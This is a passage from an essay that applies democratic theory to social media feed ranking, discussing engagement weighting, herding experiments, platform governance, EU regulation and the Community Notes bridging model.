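On a public list, heavy users have more influence because each action adds to some post's total. This matters less in a personalised feed, where a person's actions mostly affect their own feed. But heavy users also supply more of the data that trains the platform's models to predict what everyone else will do.

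A model of this kind learns by reducing its total error over all recorded cases, so someone who appears in a hundred cases affects it far more than someone who appears in one. Suppose ten readers look alike to the model. One of them sees 90 angry posts and replies to 27. The other nine see 10 angry posts each and never reply. The model has 27 replies in 180 cases, so it predicts a 15 percent chance that a similar newcomer will reply to an angry post. But the average of the ten readers' reply rates is only 3 percent (30 percent for one reader and zero for the other nine). If a like is worth one point and a reply is worth ten, predicted replies add 1.5 points to an angry post's score in the newcomer's feed, instead of the 0.3 points that a 3 percent rate would add.

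This distortion shrinks as the newcomer builds a history of not replying, so it lasts longest for people who seldom use the platform. The platform could remove it from the example by giving each reader the same total weight in training, which would lower the prediction to 3 percent. But it has little commercial reason to, because most of the posts it shows go to heavy users, and a model that fits them best will make fewer mistakes overall.

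### Turnout in elections

Not everyone votes in elections either. About a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in the 2020 presidential election, and in most elections young and poor citizens are less likely to vote than old and rich ones. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 84 percent of American adults said they used YouTube and 71 percent said they used Facebook. Judged only by who takes part, the largest platforms do at least as well as an American election.

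The inequality among those who take part is much greater on platforms than in elections. If 80 percent of old people vote and 40 percent of young people do, an average old person has twice the influence of an average young one, but nobody has more than one vote. On Naver News, the ratio was 17 to 1 between two groups whose members all took part. Supporters of democracy also regard unequal turnout as a fault in elections, so it doesn't excuse inequality in feeds. Australia, for example, fines people who don't vote.

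Defenders of engagement-weighted ranking have a stronger case when it uses viewing time, because even people who never like or reply spend time looking at posts. Ranking only by viewing time would give these silent readers some say. But it would still count someone who scrolls for five hours a day more than someone who scrolls for ten minutes, and any weight a platform moves from viewing to replying would shift influence back towards the vocal minority.

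### Position and popularity

Equal votes can still be a poor guide to what people want if the voters copy one another. Condorcet, an 18th-century French theorist, showed how much independence matters when a question has a right answer. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If the other 100 copy the first person, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Even on matters of taste, which may have no right answer, copying makes a total reflect fewer people's judgement than it seems to.

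A feed can make people's choices alike without anyone meaning to copy. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's page of popular posts and asked them to choose up to three out of ten to read. Different people saw the same ten posts in different positions. A post's odds of being chosen were about 40 percent lower in the lower half than at the top, but only 27 participants said that position had influenced them. Position had no significant effect on how participants rated the posts for relevance, trustworthiness or quality, so the extra clicks at the top came from the ranking and not from people's preferences.

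Displayed like counts can have a similar effect. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) gave 204 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, in random order and with random numbers of likes and shares. If neither the order nor the counts had mattered, each position in the list would have drawn about 10 percent of the clicks.

| | Share of clicks |
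|---|---|
| Article at the top of the list | 17.8% |
| Article at the bottom | 7.8% |
| Article with the most displayed likes | 21% |
| Article with the fewest displayed likes | 7.2% |

Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect from showing the numbers of comments and upvotes. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. The posts in Chan and colleagues' study were all already popular and covered many subjects, so people could choose by interest. In the news experiment, the articles all covered one event, and the researchers hid the outlets' names and deliberately widened the gap between low and high counts. Like counts probably matter most when people have little other information to help them choose.

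### Eight versions of the same music chart

These experiments show how position and popularity affect a single choice. The ideal way to study what happens when thousands of choices build on one another would be to run history several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to this in their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to the songs, rate them and download them.

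Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal when people chose independently. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Visitors were assigned to worlds at random, so the audiences were alike.

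In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among the independent visitors. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, as in a chart, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased. (This version combined the effect of the counts with the effect of position, so it can't show how much each contributed.)

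Salganik and colleagues concluded that markets under social influence "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". It takes several charts to see how much of a winner's success came from early luck, and a real platform produces only one. Anyone who saw just one of the eight charts would have thought it recorded the public's taste, and could have found reasons for the winner's success.

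*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants. The researchers inverted the popularity counts shown to some of them, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion didn't last for the market as a whole. Preferences therefore still influenced the outcome, even when participants saw false counts.

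### One extra upvote

The music site was artificial, and its visitors had little at stake. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report an experiment on a working news site where users vote comments up or down. They followed 101,281 comments over five months. They left 95,290 of these alone as controls, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. They gave each of the other 5,991 one artificial vote, up or down at random, as soon as its author posted it.

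The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. Artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users responded by voting the comment up, and the two reactions cancelled out. According to MIT News, herding occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

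An upvote might raise a comment's score by drawing in more people who like that sort of comment, or by leading the same kinds of people to vote more favourably. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team found little evidence of the first and clear evidence of the second, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar test on 93,019 Reddit posts. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that one random vote strongly affected a post's final score. On Reddit a vote also moves a post up or down the page, so their result may reflect both herding and the post's position.

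Herding can be reasonable, since a reader with no time to check a comment may treat other people's approval as a sign that it is sound. But a vote cast on that basis adds no new judgement, and later readers can't distinguish it from a vote based on the voter's own assessment.

Elections limit herding by keeping the running total secret until voting ends. They also keep each ballot secret, which X has partly copied. Since June 2024, only the author of a post can see who liked it. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that likes for embarrassing posts didn't rise after the change, which suggests that fear of onlookers had not been holding people back. But X still shows like counts, and visible counts produced the herding in these experiments.

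### Do feeds change the opinions they count?

A feed could also affect its own inputs more slowly, by changing what its users think. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

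The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and all of them are small.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
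| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the middle column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their views on current issues to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. The sample for switching off was about three times as large, so the lack of an effect isn't due to a smaller sample.

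Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did, and it favoured conservative posts. Among people new to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Someone who follows an activist still sees that activist's posts after switching the algorithm off. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably already followed the accounts it promoted, so turning it off left much of its influence in place.

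The two groups of users weren't alike, however. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways no survey recorded, such as wanting more control over what they see. The effect on views appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little. X's owner can also change the algorithm at will, so the rightward shift is a finding about X in 2023, not about engagement ranking in general.

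### Why Facebook and Instagram showed no effect

An earlier, larger project had seemed to show that the algorithms weren't polarizing users. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the three-month trial in which chronological feeds cut the time people spent on both platforms. Users with chronological feeds saw quite different political content, with more from moderate sources on Facebook, but their political attitudes and level of polarization didn't detectably change. In a parallel experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This also reduced engagement and partisan news clicks, again without significantly changing attitudes.

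The results from X are compatible with those from the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. That experiment only switched algorithms off, and switching the algorithm off had no effect on political views on X either. The X experiment also found no change in partisanship or affective polarization, which may be too deeply rooted to shift in a few weeks. The Facebook and Instagram result therefore shows that removing the algorithm for three months doesn't undo any effects it had already had, but it can't show that there were none.

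Another reason for caution about both experiments is that changing the feeds of a small fraction of users may miss effects that appear only when everybody's feed changes, as *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) points out. If Ben alone gets a chronological feed, his friends still see ranked feeds and still write posts that do well in them, and Ben reads those posts. So an experiment on individuals can find no effect even if the algorithm has changed what people across the platform talk about. That possibility makes the null results less conclusive, but it isn't evidence of a larger effect.

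### A loop between readers and ranking

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a platform-wide effect could arise. They assumed that readers click more on items near the top and prefer items that fit their existing views, and that readers with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$. The most popular items go to the top, where the next readers are more likely to click on them.

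When the platform raises $\eta$, engagement goes up, but extreme items also rise in the ranking because the readers who like them press the button more often. Readers with more moderate views then see those items near the top and click on some of them, which pushes the items higher. In the model, the average reader gets less accurate information, and the $\eta$ that is best for the platform is generally too high for accuracy.

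D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a version of this loop on real people. In their version, the probability that reader $u$ clicks on item $n$ in a list of $N$ items is

$$P(n) = \frac{\beta^{\,N-r_n}\, C_{s_n,s_u}}{\sum_{m} \beta^{\,N-r_m}\, C_{s_m,s_u}}$$

where $r_n$ is the item's place in the list, $C_{s_n,s_u}$ measures how strongly readers with $u$'s political leaning prefer items with $n$'s leaning, and $\beta$ measures the advantage of being one place higher. From 432 participants' clicks on randomly ordered lists, the researchers estimated that $\beta$ was about 1.09. That sounds slight, but over ten places it makes the top item more than twice as likely to get a click as an equally attractive item at the bottom ($1.09^9 \approx 2.2$).

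Participants on the far left said they would like or share about 50 percent of the articles they opened, and those on the far right about 47 percent. For everyone else the figure was between 30 and 40 percent. Giving likes and shares a fixed weight $\eta$ therefore gives people unequal influence. If $\eta$ is zero, each person's click adds 1. If $\eta$ is 100, someone who likes or shares half of what they open adds 51 points per click on average (1 + 0.5 × 100), while someone who does so 35 percent of the time adds 36. If both open the same number of articles, the extreme reader has about 1.4 times the influence of the moderate one.

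In the main experiment, 1,534 people chose from lists that changed with each choice. Some people all shared one list, and only their clicks counted. Others had separate lists for left, centre and right, and a like or share counted as much as 100 clicks. Under the second system, people on the left and the right clicked about 20 percent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20 percent less often on centrist ones. People in the centre didn't significantly change their choices.

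On the shared list, centrist articles ranked highest, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. On the list for right-leaning readers, far-right articles averaged 3.2 and centrist ones 5.5. Both systems ranked the same articles, and participants were randomly assigned to one system or the other. The participants' apparent taste in news therefore depended partly on how the platform counted it.

The experiment changed personalisation and the weight on likes at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation mattered more for polarisation. A weight of 100 is also extreme. Participants had to open exactly one article from each list, whereas a real user can ignore all ten. The experiment measured what people chose to read, but not whether reading it changed their minds.

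Germano and colleagues looked for lasting changes in survey data from Italy and the United States. After Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions", which in effect raised $\eta$, people who got political news online, especially from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side than people who didn't. This fits the model, but the two groups may have diverged for other reasons, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give.

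### Campaigns and newspapers shape voters too

No voter forms an opinion in isolation. Parties spend heavily to change people's minds, newspapers endorse candidates, and opinion polls show who is ahead. If influence disqualified a vote, no election would be valid. The effects on X were also small, and a partisan newspaper might well have as large an effect in seven weeks.

This reply shows that a preference can deserve counting even if other people influenced it. Deliberative theorists want people to influence one another by giving reasons. A place at the top of a list gives no reason, and most of the people it affected in Chan and colleagues' experiment didn't mention it. Voters, by contrast, generally know that a campaign advertisement is meant to persuade them, and a rival party can answer it.

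Elections also separate persuading from counting. A newspaper can campaign for a candidate, but it doesn't count the ballots, and the officials who do aren't supposed to campaign. A company that runs a feed does both jobs, because it chooses what people see, records how they respond and uses the responses to choose what they see next. This matters even if the company has no political aim, since the feedback loop in Germano and colleagues' model arises from ordinary clicking and liking.

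Elections have a smaller version of the same problem, because candidates can gain votes by being listed first. Some American states therefore rotate the order of names from one ballot to the next. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for feeds, such as shuffling the top few posts, so that clicks depend less on position. A platform that did this for even a small share of visits could estimate how much of a post's engagement came from its position. Shuffling wouldn't undo the influence of accounts that people already follow because the feed once recommended them.

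## What do users decide together, and who sets the rule?

A defender of personalised feeds could accept that clicks are unequal and influence one another, but reply that this doesn't matter because users aren't choosing anything together. Ana and Ben get the order that suits them, and Chloe gets the one that suits her. Similarly, nobody minds that the people of a town don't choose their breakfasts democratically, since one person's toast doesn't stop another from having porridge.

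This is a good reason not to treat one person's feed as an election result. But a platform's users read posts from a common supply, and one company's formula ranks those posts for everyone.

### What personalised feeds have in common

A personalised feed can only reorder posts that somebody has written. Suppose an author has time for one post a day and wants as many readers as possible. A patient explanation would reach the top of 200 people's feeds and an insult would reach the top of 600, so the author writes the insult. Chloe's feed would have put the explanation first, but the author never wrote it, so the other readers have still outvoted her.

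Some authors clearly respond to what gets engagement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already done well.

The ranking can also favour some content regardless of who is reading. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's "For You" feed with the chronological feed for different types of user. "For You" showed every type more right-leaning posts, whereas a ranking that only matched posts to tastes would have shown left-leaning users more left-leaning ones. Twitter's own researchers had found something similar before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. *Rabble-Rousers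 in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts their experiment with about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, though the researchers found no such advantage for extreme groups.

Neither result shows that anybody intended this. A model trained on everyone's behaviour may have learned that right-leaning posts get more engagement. If so, a left-leaning user sees more of them because of what other people do, which is a collective result.

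Users also have the same weights, or at least weights set by the same company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X can give different weights to different experimental groups. No group picks its own, so a user who thinks replies count for too much can't change how much they count.

### How experiments choose the weights

Companies choose weights largely by A/B testing. They give a random group of users a changed formula, leave the others with the old one and compare what the two groups do. Cunningham and colleagues describe launch tests that last one or two weeks and typically measure clicks, views and quality. Over 6 to 12 months, a company may also compare users who received a team's changes with a group who didn't, to see which group uses the app more. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set the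 weights to account for how common each action was, and then "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics".

An A/B test is a little like a referendum, since users' behaviour helps decide which formula the company adopts. How close the resemblance is depends on what the company measures. Suppose a new formula leads 100 heavy users to spend 30 more minutes a day on the app and 900 other users to spend 3 fewer. Total time rises by 300 minutes a day (3,000 − 2,700), so a company that judges formulas by total time adopts the new one, even though nine in ten users responded to it by spending less time on the app.

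Counting daily users treats people more equally, because each person counts at most once a day. But a change to the formula affects this number only if it changes whether someone opens the app. Someone who dislikes the new formula but will return tomorrow anyway counts as much as someone who loves it.

Many companies would like to know which ranking weights keep users for longest, but the experiments have to be so large and long that companies can try only a few combinations. The workshop found no consensus on the best method. Short tests can also mislead. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, the time they spent had fallen by only 3 percent after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. The winning formula is therefore the best of those the company thought to try, by a measure the company picked, so users have no control of the agenda, in Dahl's terms.

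### Apps that many users would rather nobody had

A/B tests and the argument that people would leave if they disliked the feed both rely on the assumption that continued use shows approval. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested that assumption by asking American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram. Their main sample included 371 students who used TikTok and 336 who didn't, and 235 who used Instagram and 25 who weren't active on it.

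The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was higher than the student's asking price, the student could be selected to deactivate and receive the full offer. Asking for more than they needed therefore couldn't raise a student's payment, but it could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

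Next, users said how much money they would need to quit if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, each student had to decide whether all participating students, including themselves, would keep or deactivate their accounts. The other students would receive the payments they had asked for. The student making the decision could demand money to accept the deactivation or give up money to bring it about.

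| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need once the others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay something for this | 60% | 46% |
| Amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

These answers may look contradictory, but they fit together. Write $u(1,X)$ for the well-being of someone who uses TikTok when a share $X$ of other students do, and $u(0,X)$ for that of someone who doesn't. Set $u(0,0)$, life without TikTok on campus, at zero. Then the average user's answers give

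$$u(1,X) - u(0,0) = -24, \qquad u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55, \qquad \text{so } u(0,X) = -79.$$

Compared with nobody having TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off, but would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. So each student does better by staying, even though students as a group would do better if they all left. The loss estimated from non-users' own answers is $65, not far from the $79 implied by users' answers.

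Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. In their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they report that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the app gone. Agreeing to leave together might not be enough, because users still wanted $39 to give up TikTok after the others had been asked to quit. Each student would be tempted to go back, so they would need a rule that bound all of them.

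Averages and votes can give different results here too. On average, Instagram users would pay to be rid of the app, but 54 percent of them wouldn't, so a vote among users would keep it.

These results probably overstate how many students feel trapped. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to take part. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. The mass shutdown was also effectively hypothetical, since it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up and no university came close. The researchers concede that this "may come close to the boundary of deception". On average, students in the Instagram experiment thought the shutdown had a 45 percent chance of happening.

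Some students may also have chosen the shutdown because it would bring their classmates money. To check for such problems, the researchers ran the same procedure with map apps. The value students placed on map apps also fell when they decided for everyone, but it remained large and positive. So the procedure may explain part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram, but it doesn't give every app a negative value.

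The students were valuing whole apps, and some may have been happy with the ranking. But their answers show why a company can't infer that people approve of something just because they keep returning to it.

### Facebook's user votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote directly on changes to its terms and data policy, and the result was binding if at least 30 percent took part. In April 2009 only 0.32 percent did, or about 640,000 of some 200 million users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three quarters of those who voted chose the company's new policy, and Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* notes that researchers had called the exercise "democracy theatre" earlier that month, and that Facebook said it would lower the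 threshold.

The turnout threshold for a binding vote was still 30 percent in November 2012, when Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments on the proposals triggered a ballot in December. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, announced that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters (88 percent) wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result would have taken about 300 million votes, and the company adopted the changes despite the majority against them.

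Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, despite emails and notices in the feed, and Facebook could fairly object that such a small group might not represent the rest. But it had waived the turnout threshold when voters agreed with it and applied it when they didn't. A random sample of users, given time to study the proposals, might have been more representative and harder to dismiss. The ballots were also about legal documents, and Facebook never held a vote on how many likes a comment should be worth.

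### Changes from the top

A company can change its ranking much faster than any electorate could. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that in February 2023 a tweet by Musk about the Super Bowl drew 9.1 million views, while President Biden's drew nearly 29 million. Musk demanded an explanation, and about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, according to the report, Twitter's code was multiplying the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempting them from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. The company later lowered the multiplier.

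Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus". In a post quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he said that six months of data on likes and views showed the claim was false, but acknowledged a brief bug. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, covered the same month and found that the algorithm amplified Musk more than any other account, by a wide margin. This fits Platformer's account but doesn't prove it, because an ordinary engagement formula might also favour such a popular author.

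In 2024 the researchers Graham and Andrejevic found another abrupt rise in views, reposts and likes on Musk's posts, relative to those of other prominent political accounts, soon after he endorsed Donald Trump. They couldn't establish the cause, and the endorsement itself may have attracted the extra attention.

A multiplier for one named account would be a clear breach of neutrality. X has also openly sold an advantage. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue check mark by 4 in their followers' feeds and by 2 in other people's. The 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers, but the ranking model still receives each author's check mark status as an input.

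Meta's treatment of politics is a less blatant case. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to draw comments and shares. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political content back to its feeds, especially for people who seemed to want it. A company can give respectable reasons for either policy. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study, for instance, didn't want the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. But Meta made both decisions itself, and users who disagreed had no procedure for reversing them.

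### What European law requires

Elected governments can restrict a platform's power to set the ranking rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections, public health and other interests, and give approved researchers access to data.

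An explanation of the main parameters can leave out a lot. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code that X released voluntarily and found 13 places where it depended on something unpublished, including the working values of all 30 ranking weights. X has since published weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that a company runs the code it releases.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for the design of its paid check mark, for its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

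Other cases deal with feeds more directly. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found Instagram and Facebook in violation because of addictive features, including personalised recommendations. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that in November the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system and told the company to change its feed.

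These cases may protect users from harm, but they don't give users a say in the weights. The feed without profiling lets each user leave the personalised formula, but the company designs that feed too. Still, the law is a form of public control, because the lawmakers who passed it answer to voters. Its main limitation is that American TikTok users can't vote in European elections.

### Lazar on the right to govern

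Even if a ranking were well chosen and harmless, the company might not have the right to impose it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that anyone who holds power over others must answer for what they use it for, how they use it and who gave them the right. Companies that try to make their systems safe or fair usually address only the first of these.

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, holds that platforms govern, because they set and enforce a community's norms. A law against shouting in the street has to be public, or nobody would know to obey it, and people can break it openly in protest. A platform, however, can make a post almost invisible without announcing any rule, and the post's author may never learn that there was anything to protest.

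Lazar imagines an extreme version of this, "Pre-Emptopolis", an online world whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its rulers don't need obedience or threats, because nobody can break the rules. But it still makes sense to ask what gives them the right to decide what is possible. So a company has to justify its authority even if it doesn't coerce its users.

To use power in the right way, Lazar argues, rulers must accept five constraints:

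- Authorship: people can influence the rules before they apply.
- Transparency: people can find out what the rules are and how their rulers apply them.
- Consistency: rulers apply the rules evenly.
- Accountability: people can hold rulers responsible for misconduct.
- Resistibility: people have reasonable opportunities to resist when the other constraints fail.

X makes its ranking more transparent by publishing the weights, but this gives users little say in the rule, because X chooses the weights before telling users about them. A secret multiplier for the owner would mean that X wasn't applying the rule consistently. Users can resist by leaving a platform, but the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted to be paid about $50 to leave one for a month.

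Meeting all five constraints still wouldn't give a company the right to govern. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about content. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook alone decided to give it authority. For Lazar, the people subject to power have to authorize it through democratic procedures. Facebook's user votes also fail this test, because the company could create and abolish them as it liked.

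Lazar argues that a platform has to rank posts somehow, and that any ranking promotes some at the expense of others, so a platform can't say that it doesn't govern and merely passes on what users choose. A platform could better defend itself by pointing out that magazine editors also decide what goes on the front page, and nobody asks readers to authorise them. Whether that comparison works depends on how easily people can leave, and most magazine readers can leave much more easily than someone whose friends are all on Instagram.

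A worldwide platform also has no obvious electorate. Its users live under different governments, and its ranking affects people who don't use it. But Lazar's argument doesn't require a referendum on every weight. Authority can pass through institutions that people have properly authorised, so a regulator answerable to a parliament might supply some of the missing authority.

### Choosing one's own values

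If users controlled their own feeds, there might be less need for anyone to govern them. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension of the same name that shows how this could work. Users choose which of 78 values, such as caring for others, to raise or lower in their X feed. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses the chosen values, and the extension reorders the feed to match.

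In interviews, 12 people who tried it said they liked the control and became more aware of the values in their feeds. In a larger study of 257 people, those who used the whole library could describe what they wanted more precisely than those who used values from a single framework. The language model agreed with human raters about 81 percent of the time on whether a post expressed a value at all. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes a similar approach with a shorter list of basic human values and lets users set a weight for each.

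Such tools let users say what they want, so the system doesn't have to infer it from an angry reply. No adjustment to the weights on clicks can do this. If democracy means people getting what they choose, this is a large improvement. It also gives each user more power over their own feed than any voter has over the result of an election.

But the menu of values limits that power. Kolluri and colleagues started with 145 values and removed those that a model couldn't judge from a single post. They removed "Diversity of Content" because it describes a whole feed, and "Control over your recommender" because it describes a platform. They had practical reasons, but they excluded things that users can't get by promoting one post over another.

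Changing your own settings also doesn't change other people's feeds. If 2 percent of users choose to see fewer hostile posts, an author who wants a large audience will still write for the other 98 percent, and a politician who benefits from hostility will still govern everyone. Since few people change their settings, the default matters more than the available options, and the company chooses the default. A platform could let users set their own weights and also vote on the default for those who don't. But that vote would give users control only if the company couldn't overrule it, as Facebook overruled a user vote in 2012.

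## How does ranking by agreement across groups work, and what kind of voting is it?

Aviv Ovadya argued in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022) that letting users choose their own ranking probably wouldn't stop journalists and politicians from benefiting from divisive posts. Ovadya wanted to change what everyone's ranking rewards, and called the alternative "bridging-based ranking".

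Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A ranking is bridging to the extent that it increases that understanding and trust. No platform can measure how much each post changes the trust between groups such as landlords and tenants, so designers rank by something easier to observe.

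Most of these systems use what Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, in which a post scores well if people who normally disagree with one another approve of it. Others score the text itself. For example, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers that rate a comment for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, nuance and respect.

Only diverse approval aggregates preferences. A classifier can give a gracious comment a high score before anyone has read it, and the score stays high even if every reader dislikes the comment. Ranking by such scores may well improve a discussion, but it is more like an editor choosing letters for a newspaper than a vote. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an essay from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, adds that people often can't tell why a classifier gave a text its score, which makes these tools a poor fit for processes that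 must be visibly fair.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, is the best-documented example of diverse approval. A volunteer writes a short note that adds context to a post, and other volunteers rate the note. X says it shows the note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, because it uses a statistical model to estimate their viewpoints from their ratings.

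Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper written partly by X's own Community Notes team, set out how the model works. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general level of ratings across all people and notes.
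- $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with that level.
- $f_u$ is the rater's position on a single scale of viewpoints, and $f_n$ is the note's slant on the same scale. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers the rating.
- $i_n$ is the support that remains after allowing for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X uses it as the note's score.

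The model has to estimate all these values from the ratings. It looks for the values that make the following sum, taken over every rating, as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}} \Big( e^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2) \Big)$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, meaning the actual rating minus the predicted one. The other terms are penalties, which keep each value near zero unless the ratings justify a larger one. The penalty is 0.15 on a note's score and 0.03 on viewpoints, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Because the first penalty is five times the second, the model tends to attribute a note's support to shared viewpoint, and only what is left to the note itself.

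The scale places people who rate notes alike close together. Nobody labels its two ends, but Selvam and colleagues say the main disagreement it captures is typically political.

To appear on X, a note generally needs a score above 0.40. According to Truong and colleagues, its slant must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from people on each side of zero. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, which directly addresses the problem of hyperactive voters. The model discards the ratings of anyone who matches the eventual outcome less than two thirds of the time. This filter is harder to reconcile with voting, because elections don't take the vote away from people who keep backing losing candidates.

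### Polis

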